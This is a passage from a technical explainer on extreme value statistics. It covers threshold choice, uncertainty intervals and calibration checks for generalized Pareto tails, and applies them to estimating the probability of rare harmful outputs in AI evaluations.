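| 2.6 | 0.98 | −0.27 | 0.21 | 6.2 |
| 2.7 | 0.99 | −0.30 | 0.23 | 6.0 |

A third plot, based on the Pickands estimator, suggested thresholds of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.8. The maximum-likelihood estimates of the shape parameter at those thresholds were 0.041, 0.029 and 0.098.

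The thresholds at the two ends of the table lead to very different forecasts. If the index rises by more than 2.7% on a given day, the probability that the rise exceeds 7% is about 1 in 260 under the tail fitted with a threshold of 0.4, but zero under the tail fitted with a threshold of 2.7.

The shape estimates at thresholds 0.4 and 2.7 differ by 0.36, only about 1.6 times the standard error at 2.7, so the data do not clearly favor either threshold. The lower threshold, 0.4, therefore satisfies the rule for stability plots, but partly because the estimates at the highest thresholds are too uncertain to exclude it.

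Hu and Scarrott then fitted the full splice, with a grid of thresholds from 0.2 to 2.0 in steps of 0.1.

| Model | Selected threshold | Shape ξ | Log-likelihood | Parameters | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian and upper GPD, Gaussian-based tail fraction | 0.2 | 0.020 | −8,208.6 | 5 | 12 seconds |
| Gaussian and upper GPD, free tail fraction | 0.2 | 0.020 | −8,053.6 | 6 | 13 seconds |
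| Lower GPD, Gaussian and upper GPD | 0.4 | 0.063 | −8,030.6 | 8 | 634 seconds |

When the model had only an upper tail, both versions selected 0.2, the lowest threshold on the grid. The Gaussian fitted in the first version has about 41% of its probability above 0.2, so the "tail" would include many ordinary days.

The Gaussian body caused this, because stock returns have more extreme values in both directions, and more values close to the centre, than a Gaussian allows. A Gaussian wide enough to cover the large losses is too wide for the ordinary days. Lowering the threshold shifts more of the data from the Gaussian to the more flexible GPD, which raises the likelihood even though the lower threshold is a poor place to start the tail. Hu and Scarrott regard a threshold estimate at the bottom of the grid as a common sign of a badly chosen body.

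Freeing the tail fraction added one parameter and raised the log-likelihood by 155, a very large improvement, but the selected threshold stayed at 0.2, so this problem remained.

Adding a GPD for the large losses moved the upper threshold to 0.4 and the shape from 0.020 to 0.063, in line with the lowest threshold suggested by the plots. So a poor fit to the largest losses had changed the estimated tail for the largest gains. The same could happen with severity scores if, for example, a large group of refusals received very low scores and stretched the Gaussian downward. With the added GPD, the search took about 50 times as long because it had to try all 361 pairs of lower and upper thresholds.

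### Why Gaussian data are difficult too

Choosing a threshold is difficult even when the scores are Gaussian, because a Gaussian tail approaches its exponential limit very slowly. The table shows the results of attaching an exponential tail to a standard Gaussian at various thresholds, with σ chosen so that the densities meet. The true probability of exceeding five standard deviations is 1 in 3.5 million.

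| Threshold | Exceedances in 10,000 scores | Scale σ | Estimated probability of exceeding 5 | Overstated by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 500 | 0.485 | 1 in 20,000 | 172 |
| 99th percentile | 100 | 0.375 | 1 in 124,000 | 28 |
| 99.9th percentile | 10 | 0.297 | 1 in 620,000 | 5.6 |
| 99.99th percentile | 1 | 0.253 | 1 in 1.6 million | 2.2 |

Fitting the exponential by maximum likelihood sets σ to the average excess. With the threshold at the 95th percentile, this reduces the error, but the estimate is still about 57 times too high. A much higher threshold would help, but a sample of 10,000 has too few exceedances there to fit a tail model.

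An analyst would probably not see the problem in a mean-excess plot. For a standard Gaussian, the average excess falls from 0.42 at the 95th percentile to 0.34 at the 99th. In a sample of 2,000, only about 20 scores exceed the 99th percentile, and their average excess has a standard error of about 0.07. The decline of 0.08 is barely larger than this standard error, so the plot could easily look level, as it would for an exponential tail.

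Estimating the shape instead of fixing it at zero tends to cause the opposite error. At any usable threshold, the GPD that best follows a Gaussian tail has a negative shape, as it did with the smooth join. Even at a threshold that only one score in a million exceeds, the shape is about −0.04. The Gaussian's effective shape keeps rising toward zero beyond the threshold, but a GPD's shape is constant, so the fitted tail ends too soon.

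Murphy and colleagues measured this error on 500 samples of 2,000 Gaussian values each. For each sample, they chose the threshold automatically, fitted a GPD with a free shape parameter and estimated the level that one value in 200,000 exceeds. The correct level is 4.42 standard deviations, but the estimates averaged about 3.90. A Gaussian value exceeds 3.90 about once in 20,000 draws, which is about ten times as often as intended.

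An evaluator mainly worried about underestimating a harm might therefore fix the shape at zero. For Gaussian scores, this makes the estimate too high, which is the safer error. But the estimate can still be too low if the true tail is heavier than exponential, and test scores can rarely rule that out.

### Selecting a threshold automatically

Many methods can replace visual judgement, and a 2012 review by Scarrott and MacDonald covers the older ones. Some test whether the estimated shape is stable, some test how well the GPD fits, and others minimise a theoretical estimate of the error. Spliced models instead estimate the threshold together with the other parameters.

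Murphy and colleagues leave spliced models out of their comparison. They accept that these models can account for uncertainty about the threshold, but object that the results depend strongly on the model chosen for the body, which is likely to bias both the threshold and the tail. The Standard and Poor's example supports this objection. An analyst can avoid the problem by choosing the threshold from the upper scores alone, then fitting the splice with that threshold fixed and the tail fraction free. The Gaussian then cannot affect the tail.

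To choose the threshold, Murphy and colleagues propose drawing 100 bootstrap samples (random samples of the exceedances, drawn with replacement) for each candidate. They fit a GPD to each sample and measure the average distance between the fitted quantiles and the sample quantiles at 500 equally spaced probabilities. They then choose the candidate with the smallest average distance over the 100 samples. Low thresholds give larger distances because the GPD has the wrong form there, and very high thresholds do so because the fits vary too much.

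The comparison included methods by Wadsworth and by Northrop and colleagues. Wadsworth's method looks for the point where changes in the estimated shape from one threshold to the next start to resemble random noise. The method by Northrop and colleagues selects the threshold whose fitted model best predicts high values left out of the fit. In a simulation where the density jumped at the true threshold of 1.0, the typical error in the selected threshold was 0.05 for the new method, 0.35 for Wadsworth's and 0.54 for Northrop and colleagues'. Severity scores are unlikely to have such a clear jump.

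A harder simulation, with a smooth density, is more informative. All three methods had typical threshold errors between 0.53 and 0.63, and the new method's thresholds were about half a unit too low on average. The new method still gave the best estimates, from samples of 1,000, of the level that one value in 100,000 exceeds. Its typical error was 3.0, compared with 4.5 for Wadsworth's method and 5.6 for that of Northrop and colleagues, because its thresholds varied much less between samples, which outweighed their bias.

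The methods also differed in how much they depended on the list of candidate thresholds. Murphy and colleagues tried seven lists for the River Nidd. Their method always selected a threshold within the lowest 3% of the flows. The method of Northrop and colleagues selected thresholds anywhere from the minimum to the 80th percentile. Wadsworth's method failed on four of the lists, and on the other three its thresholds ranged from the minimum to the 90th percentile.

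*Threshold Selection in Univariate Extreme Value Analysis* (Schneider, Krajina and Krivobokova, 2019) introduces two procedures for choosing the threshold of a heavy tail without manual settings. One measures how far the gaps between the logarithms of the largest values depart from an exponential distribution. The other estimates the error of the Hill estimator, a standard estimator of the shape of a heavy tail. Both assume a heavy tail, which is risky for severity scores because it rules out exponential and bounded tails from the start.

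### Including the uncertainty about the threshold

An automatic method makes the choice repeatable, but the selected threshold is still an estimate. A confidence interval that treats the threshold as known is therefore too narrow. This problem affects Wadsworth's method, the procedures of Schneider and colleagues, and a grid search if the threshold is then held fixed. Two of the approaches above include a way to avoid it.

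Northrop and colleagues average forecasts over a set of candidate thresholds. They fit a Bayesian tail model at each threshold and measure how well it predicts each observation when that observation is left out. Thresholds whose models predict better get more weight in the average. The final forecast therefore accounts for uncertainty about the threshold as well as the scale and shape.

Wave heights from the Gulf of Mexico show a limit of this approach. With the threshold at the 75th percentile of 315 storms, the median forecast for the highest significant wave height (a measure of how rough the sea is) in 10,000 years was 56.7 metres. The largest value ever measured in the ocean was 20.63 metres. With so few exceedances, the data could not rule out very heavy tails, and those tails dominated the forecast. At the 95th percentile, which left 16 exceedances, the posterior probability of a shape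 parameter above 0.5 was 20%. Northrop and colleagues suggest using prior knowledge about the shape in such cases. Physical limits on waves provide some of this knowledge, but it is less clear what would provide it for harmful outputs.

Murphy and colleagues use a double bootstrap instead. Applied to the graded outputs, it would first draw 10,000 scores with replacement from the original 10,000, select a threshold for this new sample and fit a GPD above it. It would then simulate 200 sets of exceedances from the fitted GPD, refit the tail to each set and calculate the probability of a score above 15. Repeating this for 200 resamples gives 40,000 tail probabilities, and the middle 95% of them form the interval. If many of the fitted tails end below 15, the lower end will be zero.

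The next table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the correct level in two of their simulations, each with 500 samples. The population in the first simulation has a smooth density and an exact GPD tail above 1.0, and the population in the second is Gaussian.

| Population and sample size | Share of values above the estimated level | Threshold treated as known | Threshold uncertainty included |
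|---|---|---|---|
| Exact GPD tail, 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 83% | 95% |
| Exact GPD tail, 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 80% | 95% |
| Exact GPD tail, 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 79% | 94% |
| Gaussian, 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 75% | 87% |
| Gaussian, 2,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 62% | 81% |
| Gaussian, 2,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 51% | 76% |

When the data had a true GPD tail, including the uncertainty about the threshold almost completely corrected the intervals, making them about 50% to 60% wider. For Gaussian data, this helped a great deal but not enough. Wider intervals can account for random variation in the choice of threshold, but they do not remove the bias present at every threshold the sample can support. Murphy and colleagues conclude that every threshold within a sample of realistic size may be too low for Gaussian data.

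In the last row, a value as extreme as the estimated level would occur on average once in 100 samples of the same size. Estimating the probability of a one-in-a-million harm from 10,000 graded outputs requires the same degree of extrapolation.

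## How much data a tail estimate needs

Even if the threshold is right and the scores above it follow a GPD exactly, 10,000 outputs give only a rough estimate of how likely a one-in-a-million harm is. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 scores exceed the threshold u, and the true tail is exponential, with shape ξ = 0 and scale σ = 1. About one output in a million will then score more than 10.8 above u, since 0.05 × exp(−10.8) is about one in a million. But the highest of the 500 scores will typically be only about 6.6 above u.

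### From parameter errors to the tail probability

Smith (1987), in *Estimating Tails of Probability Distributions*, studied how maximum-likelihood estimates of a GPD tail behave in large samples. Lecture notes for UNC's *STOR 834* (2025) give the result for k exceedances, which holds when ξ is above −1/2:

variance of the estimated σ = 2(1 + ξ)σ²/k,

variance of the estimated ξ = (1 + ξ)²/k,

covariance of the two = −(1 + ξ)σ/k.

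With 500 exceedances, the standard errors are 0.063 for the scale and 0.045 for the shape. The covariance between the two estimates is negative because a slightly heavier tail with a smaller scale fits the same exceedances almost as well.

The next step is to see how these errors affect the logarithm of the tail probability p. Write z for (x − u)/σ, the distance from the threshold to the harmful level in units of the scale. When ξ is near zero, small errors Δσ and Δξ change log p by approximately

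z Δσ/σ + (z²/2) Δξ.

Here z is 10.8, so the scale error is multiplied by 10.8 and the shape error by 58.5. An error of one standard error in the scale alone changes the probability by a factor of 2, and an error of one standard error in the shape alone changes it by a factor of 14.

Combining the variances and the covariance, and adding the small error in the tail fraction φ, gives

variance of log p = z² [1 + (z/2 − 1)²]/k + (1 − φ)/k.

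In the example, the variance of log p is 4.79, so its standard error is 2.19. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 4.29, in each direction, which is a factor of about 73 in p. If the estimate were exactly right, the interval would run from 1 in 73 million to 1 in 14,000.

The width depends strongly on how rare the harm is. The table keeps the same 500 exceedances and changes only the target.

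| True probability | 95% factor each way, shape estimated | 95% factor each way, shape fixed at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 13 | 2.1 |
| 1 in a million | 73 | 2.6 |
| 1 in 10 million | 665 | 3.2 |

More data helps, but slowly. For a one-in-a-million harm, the factor falls from 73 to 10 with about 35,000 outputs, and to 2 with about 380,000. Comparing the tails of two models takes even more data.

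### Precision that comes from an assumption

Fixing the shape at zero removes the term (z/2 − 1)², which accounts for about 95% of the variance. The factor drops from 73 to 2.6 with the same data, so all of the added precision comes from assuming that the tail is exponential.

If that assumption is slightly wrong, the narrow interval can lie far from the true probability. Suppose the true shape is 0.05. With 500 exceedances, that is only about one standard error from zero, too close to distinguish reliably. An exponential tail fitted to a typical sample would put the probability of a one-in-a-million harm at about 1 in 17 million, with a 95% interval extending by a factor of only 3.3 each way.

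The same trade-off appears in real data. *Wind and Wave Extremes over the World Oceans from Very Large Ensembles* (2014) presents exponential estimates in its main text and reports that the GPD intervals are much wider. In *Characterization of the frequency of extreme events by the Generalized Pareto Distribution*, moving the shape parameter from one end of its 90% interval to the other changed the tail probability by a factor of 14.

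Tail estimates from language models' toxicity scores also have wide intervals. Zhou estimated a shape parameter of 0.69 from 100 exceedances, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 1.00.

### Profile-likelihood and bootstrap intervals

The factor of 73 comes from the delta method, which treats log p as a straight-line function of the parameters and so gives the same factor in both directions, but the real relationship is curved. A shape of 0.09 with a scale of 0.91 gives a probability of 1 in 65,000, which is 15 times too high. A shape of −0.09 with a scale of 1.09 gives about 1 in 1.3 trillion, which is more than a million times too low. The two pairs fit the exceedances about equally well, and both are about two standard errors from the true values.

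A profile-likelihood interval allows for this asymmetry. For each candidate tail probability, the analyst finds the best-fitting scale and shape that give exactly that probability. The 95% interval contains every candidate whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. If the 500 exceedances followed the exponential curve closely, the upper end would be 1 in 50,000, about 20 times the true probability, and the lower end would be thousands of times smaller than the true probability.

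Bootstrap intervals, which come from refitting the tail to resampled scores, can also be asymmetric, but no resample can contain a score above the highest one observed.

Studies that compare the methods mostly favour the profile likelihood:

- Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, tested upper limits that a new score should exceed with a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Their largest samples had the same size as the example, with 10,000 scores and 500 exceedances. With heavy-tailed data and an exact underlying prediction model, the profile limits were high enough on average in every setting, while the bootstrap and delta-method limits fell slightly short for the rarest events. When a neural network supplied the predictions, even the profile limit fell slightly short at 1 in 100,000 with 10,000 scores.
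- Belzile and Davison (2020), in *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes*, used only 20 to 60 exceedances. Delta-method upper limits that should have been too low 5% of the time were too low 20% to 30% of the time, even on a log scale. Profile limits did much better, but they could still be too low more than twice as often as intended.
- *Inference for extreme values under threshold-based stopping rules* (2019) chose profile likelihood after finding that bootstrap intervals contained the true value too rarely.

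The profile and bootstrap methods do not always differ much. Murphy and colleagues used both to calculate intervals for the shape parameter, and the results were very similar.

The profile likelihood can also be hard to compute. In Pasche and colleagues' most extreme setting, the calculation failed in 85% of runs with 50 exceedances, but in none with 500. They recommend the bootstrap when the profile likelihood calculation fails. With 500 exceedances, an evaluator can reasonably use the profile likelihood and treat the factor of 73 as a rough guide to the uncertainty.

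### What plain counting gives

Counting harmful outputs can bound their probability without a tail model. If each output is harmful with probability p, the chance that n independent outputs contain no harm is (1 − p)^n, or approximately exp(−np). This chance is 5% when np is about 3, so if none of the n outputs is harmful, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 10,000 outputs, the bound is about 3 in 10,000.

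That bound is one-sided, so the right comparison is a one-sided limit from the GPD. By the delta method, the GPD's 95% upper limit is about 37 times the estimate, or 1 in 27,000 if the estimate is exactly right. This is about eight times lower than the rule-of-three bound, but the evaluator has to assume that the GPD still holds well beyond the highest score in the sample. The rule of three requires only that the outputs are independent and come from the same mix of prompts as the outputs of interest.

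Counting harmful outputs in a sample of this size cannot distinguish a one-in-a-million harm from a one-in-a-billion harm, because the count would almost always be zero for both. The GPD gives an estimate in both cases, but with so few data the estimate's lower limit is nearly meaningless.

### When counting needs fewer samples

Ahn, Juneja and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities Under Varying Distributional Assumptions*, compared counting with fitted distributions under a strict target. The estimate had to be within 10% of the true probability in 95% of repeated samples. They put the number of samples that counting needs at roughly 480/p, or 480 million for a one-in-a-million event. The usual normal approximation gives 384/p. (Their own formula gives about 1,107/p with natural logarithms, and 480/p only with base-10 logarithms.)

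Knowing the correct family of distributions greatly reduces this number. The table's middle column shows how Ahn and colleagues' bounds grow as p shrinks, and the last column gives large-sample approximations for the same target.

| What the analyst knows | Growth in samples needed | Samples for p = 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (counting) | 1/p | 384 million |
| Gaussian, variance known | log(1/p) | 9,400 |
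| Gaussian, variance unknown | [log(1/p)]² | 116,000 |
| Exponential | [log(1/p)]² | 73,000 |
| Pareto, starting point known | [log(1/p)]² | 73,000 |

These savings in data disappear if the assumed distribution family is wrong. Ahn and colleagues give the example of a dataset with mean 10 and variance 2. A Gaussian fitted to it puts the probability of a value above 16.3 at about 4.2 in a million, while a GPD fitted to the same data gives a probability about 1,000 times higher.

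They do not explain how they fitted the GPD, but an exponential curve with the same mean and variance reproduces the gap. That curve starts at 8.6, whereas the Gaussian has 16% of its probability below that point. A plot of the data would show which curve was wrong. The example shows the risk of choosing a distribution family from the mean and variance alone, but two tails fitted above the same threshold could be much harder to tell apart.

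The results for the GPD itself were much less encouraging. Ahn and colleagues drew samples from an exact GPD with a shape of 0.5, so the only difficulty was estimating its parameters. Their GPD method needed more samples than counting occurrences for probabilities of about one in a million and above, and could need fewer only for rarer events.

In a second experiment, the researchers used data with a heavy tail that was only approximately a GPD. Even with more than a billion samples, their estimate of a probability near one in a million was not within 10% of the truth at any threshold they tried. They conclude that counting may be more reliable than extreme value theory for probabilities between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, where analysts often use the theory.

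Ahn and colleagues also question the 95% confidence level. If an estimate fails 5% of the time, and a cautious analyst treats each failure as if the harm were certain, the overall risk is at least 5%, however small the estimated probability. They suggest a failure rate about as small as p. For a one-in-a-million harm, their formula for counting then requires about four times as many samples as it does at 95% confidence.

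### How far the result carries

Much of the GPD's poor performance comes from the estimator. Ahn and colleagues estimated the shape with a version of the Hill estimator, which averages the logarithms of the largest values relative to a cutoff. This works well for a pure power law, but a GPD approaches a power law only gradually. For their test distribution, the Hill estimate from the top 1% of values averages 0.536, while the true shape is 0.5. With their formula for the scale, that error alone makes the estimate of a one-in-a-million probability almost double the true value. Using fewer values reduces the bias but increases the random error.

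Maximum likelihood does not have this bias when the data follow a GPD exactly. The covariance formulas above imply that it would need about 430,000 samples to meet the same 10% target on the same distribution, roughly a thousandth of the 384 million that counting needs. If only the top 5% of scores followed the GPD, it would need about 4.7 million, which is still far fewer than counting. So Ahn and colleagues' result does not show that counting beats every GPD fit when the probability is one in a million.

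The GPD experiments also cover only heavy tails, but severity scores may have exponential or bounded tails. The Hill estimator cannot represent either, because it always gives a positive shape. With maximum likelihood, the probability is harder to estimate when the tail is lighter. For 500 exceedances and a target probability of one in a million, the 95% factor is about 9 for a shape of 0.5, 20 for 0.2, 73 for zero and over 200 for −0.1. In the exponential example, meeting the 10% target would take about 18 million outputs. That is about a twentieth as many as counting would take, but far more than most evaluations contain.

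But few safety decisions depend on a 10% difference. An evaluator may only need to know whether a harm's probability is closer to one in a million or one in 10,000. If the tail is exactly exponential, about 35,000 outputs would be enough to estimate the probability within a factor of ten. Counting cases would take three million outputs for a good chance of seeing even one.

Bai, Lam and Engelke (2022), in *Rare-Event Simulation Without Variance Reduction*, tested maximum likelihood on simulated data whose tails were not exactly GPDs. They drew a million samples, estimated a rare probability from them, and repeated this 1,000 times. In one experiment the data were Gaussian and the true probability was 1.05 in a million. Counting how often the event occurred gave an average estimate of 1.13 in a million with a standard deviation of 1.05 in a million, and more than 30% of the estimates were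 zero. Fitting a GPD to the top 0.1% of samples gave an average of 1.01 in a million with a standard deviation of 0.61 in a million. Counting would have needed about 2.8 million samples to be as precise.

The GPD's advantage over counting was greater with heavy tails. For the heaviest tail tested, and a probability of about one in 10 million, counting would have required 25 times as many samples to match the GPD's precision.

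The estimates still depended on the threshold. When Bai and colleagues fitted the GPD to the top 1% of the Gaussian data, the estimates varied less but averaged only 0.59 in a million, a little over half the true value. The top 0.1% of 10,000 outputs is 10 outputs, too few to fit, so a sample of that size needs a lower threshold. The factor of 73 does not include the bias this introduces.

The GPD also failed when the event was too rare. For a Gaussian probability of 1.27 in 10 billion, the middle half of the estimates from the top 0.1% ranged from about 3 in a billion billion to 2 in 10 billion. A million samples would contain 0.0001 such events on average, compared with 1 and 0.1 in the two experiments where the GPD did well. For a one-in-a-million harm, 10,000 outputs would contain 0.01 events on average, which is between the successes and the failure.

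## Checking whether tail probabilities are calibrated

An analyst can check a fitted tail against the exceedances used to fit it, against new data, or against artificial data with known tail probabilities. The first two checks can reveal a wrong tail only at scores that appear often enough in the data to estimate their frequency. Even distinguishing a harm that occurs once in a million outputs from one that occurs once in 100,000 takes several hundred thousand new outputs.

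### Plots and tests on the exceedances

A quantile plot is the simplest check. The analyst sorts the exceedances and plots each one against the value that the fitted GPD predicts for its rank. If the fit is good, the points lie near a diagonal line. The plot makes a badly wrong curve easy to see, but it is least informative for the highest scores. Suppose the 200 exceedances in the graded-outputs example really follow an exponential tail above 5 with scale 1. In 95% of samples, the middle exceedance would lie within about 0.14 of its predicted score of 5.7, but the highest could lie anywhere from 9 to 14. The highest points are therefore weak evidence about the model, whether they lie on the line or well off it.

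The Anderson–Darling test reduces the comparison to one number. For k exceedances it calculates

A² = k ∫ (Gₖ − G)² / [G(1 − G)] dG,

where G is the fitted distribution function and Gₖ(x) is the observed share of exceedances no higher than x. A large A² gives a small p-value, which is evidence against the GPD. The denominator gives extra weight to gaps at both ends of the tail, but only enough to offset the smaller random variation there. The few highest scores therefore still have little influence on the result.

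Zhou's toxicity scores show how much the test depends on sample size. The fits to only 100 exceedances passed even though their shape estimates were unreliable. With 30,000 prompts and about 1,500 exceedances per model, the test rejected the GPD for three of four language models. All four passed after Zhou put the scores on a different scale and raised the threshold to the 99th percentile. But that threshold left only about 300 exceedances per model, fewer than the 500 Zhou's protocol requires, so some of the improvement may reflect a weaker test.

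A return-level plot extends the fitted curve beyond the data. It shows the score that one output in m exceeds, for increasing values of m. With tail fraction φ, that score is

u + (σ/ξ)[(mφ)^ξ − 1], or u + σ log(mφ) when ξ is zero.

With m on a logarithmic scale, an exponential tail gives a straight line, a heavy tail bends upward and a bounded tail levels off. In the example, one output in 10,000 exceeds a score of 9.1, 10.3 or 12.0 for shape parameters of −0.1, 0 and 0.1, respectively. One output in a million exceeds 11.3, 14.9 or 21.9. The observed points end near one in 10,000, so the plot shows how far the candidate curves diverge beyond the data, but not which one is right.

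### Probability integral transforms above the threshold

The probability integral transform (PIT) of a score is the probability the model assigns to scores at or below it. If the model is correct, the PIT values of new scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A histogram of all the values is a standard check, but it shows little about the tail. With 10,000 outputs and ten bars, all 200 exceedances fall in the last bar, among about 800 ordinary outputs.

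The remedy is to calculate the transform within the tail. For a score y above a level t, the excess PIT is

z = [F(y) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)],

where F is the model's distribution function. These values should also be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many near 1 mean that the model's tail is too light.

The check is fairest on held-out scores, because fitting pulls the curve toward the data used to fit it. It also needs many exceedances. If the fitted tail is exponential but the true shape is 0.1, with the same scale, about 2.3% of the excess PIT values will exceed 0.99 instead of 1%. Among 200 exceedances, that is four or five values instead of two, which could easily be chance. Among 2,000, it is about 45 instead of 20, which is clear evidence that the true tail is heavier than the fitted one.

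### Occurrence and severity

Even perfectly uniform excess PIT values do not make a tail probability right, because they ignore how often scores pass the threshold. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, therefore define tail calibration by two conditions, which must hold in the limit as the level t rises toward the top of the range:

- Occurrence: the true probability of exceeding t, divided by the average forecast probability of exceeding it, approaches 1.
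- Severity: among the scores that do exceed t, the distribution of the excess PIT approaches a uniform one.

Tail probabilities can be miscalibrated even if the GPD describes the severity of exceedances perfectly, because a Gaussian-based tail fraction that is too low violates the occurrence condition.

Checking how often extreme values occur is also not enough when forecasts differ from case to case, as they would if an evaluator made a separate forecast for each type of prompt. Allen and colleagues construct a forecaster whose average exceedance probability is exactly right at every level, but whose high and low forecasts are unrelated to which cases turn out high or low. When an extreme value occurs, this forecaster's distribution badly underestimates its size.

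Tail calibration is easier to check when the splice gives every output the same distribution. Allen and colleagues prove that such a splice is tail-calibrated whenever the occurrence ratio approaches 1 as the level rises, because correct exceedance probabilities at all high levels also determine the distribution of the excesses. A ratio of 1 at a single level is much weaker evidence, especially at the threshold u. When the tail fraction is a free parameter, the ratio there equals 1 on the fitting data by construction, so the analyst has to check higher levels or new data.

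The analyst can check both conditions in one plot. For each w between 0 and 1, the analyst counts the scores above t with an excess PIT of at most w, and divides by the expected number of scores above t under the model. The result should be close to w. If it isn't, separate plots of occurrence and severity can show which condition fails.

Allen and colleagues applied these checks to 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe. They compared a logistic distribution, whose tail is roughly exponential, with a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution, which can have a heavy tail. Both looked well calibrated overall, but the logistic tail was much too light. At 10 and 15 millimetres, roughly the 99th and 99.5th percentiles, the logistic forecasts failed a binomial test of occurrence and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of severity, with p-values of essentially zero.

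The GEV forecasts did far better, but not perfectly. Their p-values at 15 millimetres were 0.04 for occurrence and 0.83 for severity. Both tests assumed independent observations, which is doubtful for rainfall at neighbouring stations on the same day.

### Why average scores mislead

Despite their bad tail, the logistic rainfall forecasts scored about 1% better than the GEV forecasts on the usual average score, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The CRPS measures the squared distance between the forecast distribution function and a step at the observed value. Another common choice is the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the forecast density at the observed value. Lower is better for both scores, and both are proper, meaning that no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution. But most observations are ordinary, so differences in the tail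 barely affect the average.

Scoring only the extreme cases rewards forecasters who always predict disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows this effect with 10,000 simulated observations. Each observation comes from a normal distribution whose mean varies. The perfect forecaster knows the mean, the unconditional forecaster knows only the overall distribution, and the extremist knows the mean but adds 2.5 to it.

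| Forecaster | Log score, all observations | Log score, highest 5% only | Censored likelihood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.22 | 2.30 | 0.164 |
| Unconditional | 1.42 | 3.03 | 0.204 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 | 2.205 |

The extremist has by far the worst score over all observations but the best over the highest 5%. An AI evaluator who gave every model a high probability of disaster would also look skilful if people examined forecasts only after a serious incident.

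The same reversal appeared in forecasts of US economic growth from 1985 to 2011. A model with changing volatility scored best over all quarters, but a simpler model with constant volatility scored best in the roughly 10% of quarters with the lowest growth.

The last column of the table uses a weighted score, which emphasises the tail without discarding the other cases. For an observation above a chosen level r, the censored likelihood score is minus the logarithm of the forecast density, as usual. For any other observation, it is minus the logarithm of the forecast probability of staying at or below r. A forecaster who exaggerates the tail therefore scores worse on every observation at or below r. The threshold-weighted CRPS similarly measures the distance between the distribution functions only above r. With r at the 95th percentile, both scores ranked the perfect forecaster first and the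 extremist last.

But weighted scores fail when r is above all the data. None of the 10,000 graded outputs scored above 15, so with r set at 15, the total censored likelihood score is about 10,000 times the forecast probability of exceeding 15. This total is 0.20 for a shape of 0.1, 0.009 for a shape of zero, and exactly zero for a shape of −0.1. Lower scores are better, so the model that gives the harm zero probability scores best. Lerch and colleagues found this problem in simulations with 100 heavy-tailed observations. As r rose, tests based on weighted scores increasingly favoured a normal distribution over a forecast that was half normal and half the true distribution.

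Weighted scores may not detect a wrong tail more reliably than the ordinary logarithmic score. The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that when one of two forecasts is the true distribution, the most powerful test uses their likelihood ratio, which is equivalent to comparing their total logarithmic scores. In one of Lerch and colleagues' simulations, the ordinary logarithmic score was much better than the weighted scores at detecting the wrong distribution when r was extreme.

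Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove a more general limit. For any proper score and any true distribution, if some allowed distribution has a heavier tail, a forecast with the wrong tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible. They prove this by mixing a small share λ of the heavier-tailed distribution into the true one. As λ shrinks, the expected score approaches the optimum, but the heavier-tailed distribution still determines how the far tail behaves.

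For the graded outputs, suppose the exponential tail is correct, so that the probability of a score above 15 is 1 in 1.1 million. A second forecast mixes in one part in 100,000 of a distribution whose scores are all above 15. This makes the forecast probability of serious harm 12 times too high, yet it worsens the expected total logarithmic score over 10,000 outputs by at most 0.1. Random variation could easily hide a difference that small.

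The reverse error, forecasting only the exponential tail when the mixture is the true distribution, is more dangerous. About 90% of tests with 10,000 outputs will contain nothing from the extra component, and in those tests no score can penalise the forecast for omitting it.

The theorem implies only that the difference in average score between a wrong tail and the right one can be too small to notice, not that the wrong tail scores better. Allen and colleagues prove that using several scores at once does not avoid the problem. Brehmer and Strokorb point out that analysts often need a high quantile instead of the shape parameter, and scores can assess quantiles. However, *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that evaluating rare events can take large samples even with a suitable score.

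### Training forecasts to have calibrated tails

A good average score does not guarantee a calibrated tail, so another approach is to include tail calibration in the training objective. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) tried this with three-day wind forecasts for 124 UK weather stations, counting speeds above 12.5 metres per second, about the 97.5th percentile, as extreme.

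In a first experiment, 100 versions of a neural network were trained with the ordinary CRPS, differing only in the random elements of training. They had nearly the same average score and overall calibration on new data, but some were reasonably calibrated in the tail and others were badly wrong. An evaluator who chose among them by average score would have been choosing almost at random with respect to tail calibration.

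Wessel and colleagues then added either a threshold-weighted CRPS or a direct penalty for tail miscalibration in both occurrence and severity. For the simplest of their three types of model, the penalty reduced tail miscalibration by 65% on new data but increased overall miscalibration by 187%. The increase was smaller than the reduction in absolute terms because overall calibration had been good to begin with. For the neural networks, the penalty improved average tail calibration by only 2%, while the threshold-weighted CRPS improved it by 49%.

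Another penalty, which covered severity alone, made the excess PIT values more uniform but every other measure much worse. Scoring only the extreme cases has a similar effect.

The trade-off between tail and overall calibration arises when the same parameters describe both ordinary and extreme values. A splice with a free tail fraction and a fixed threshold should mostly avoid it, because the GPD can change without affecting the Gaussian. But this kind of training still needs observed extremes, and Wessel and colleagues had too little data to study the higher wind speeds they were interested in.

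### Backtests in finance

Counting exceedances in held-out data is a more direct test of a tail probability. Financial analysts do this routinely for value-at-risk, the threshold that a portfolio's loss should exceed with a stated probability. In a backtest, they forecast each day's value-at-risk from earlier data, then count the violations, the days when the loss exceeded the forecast.

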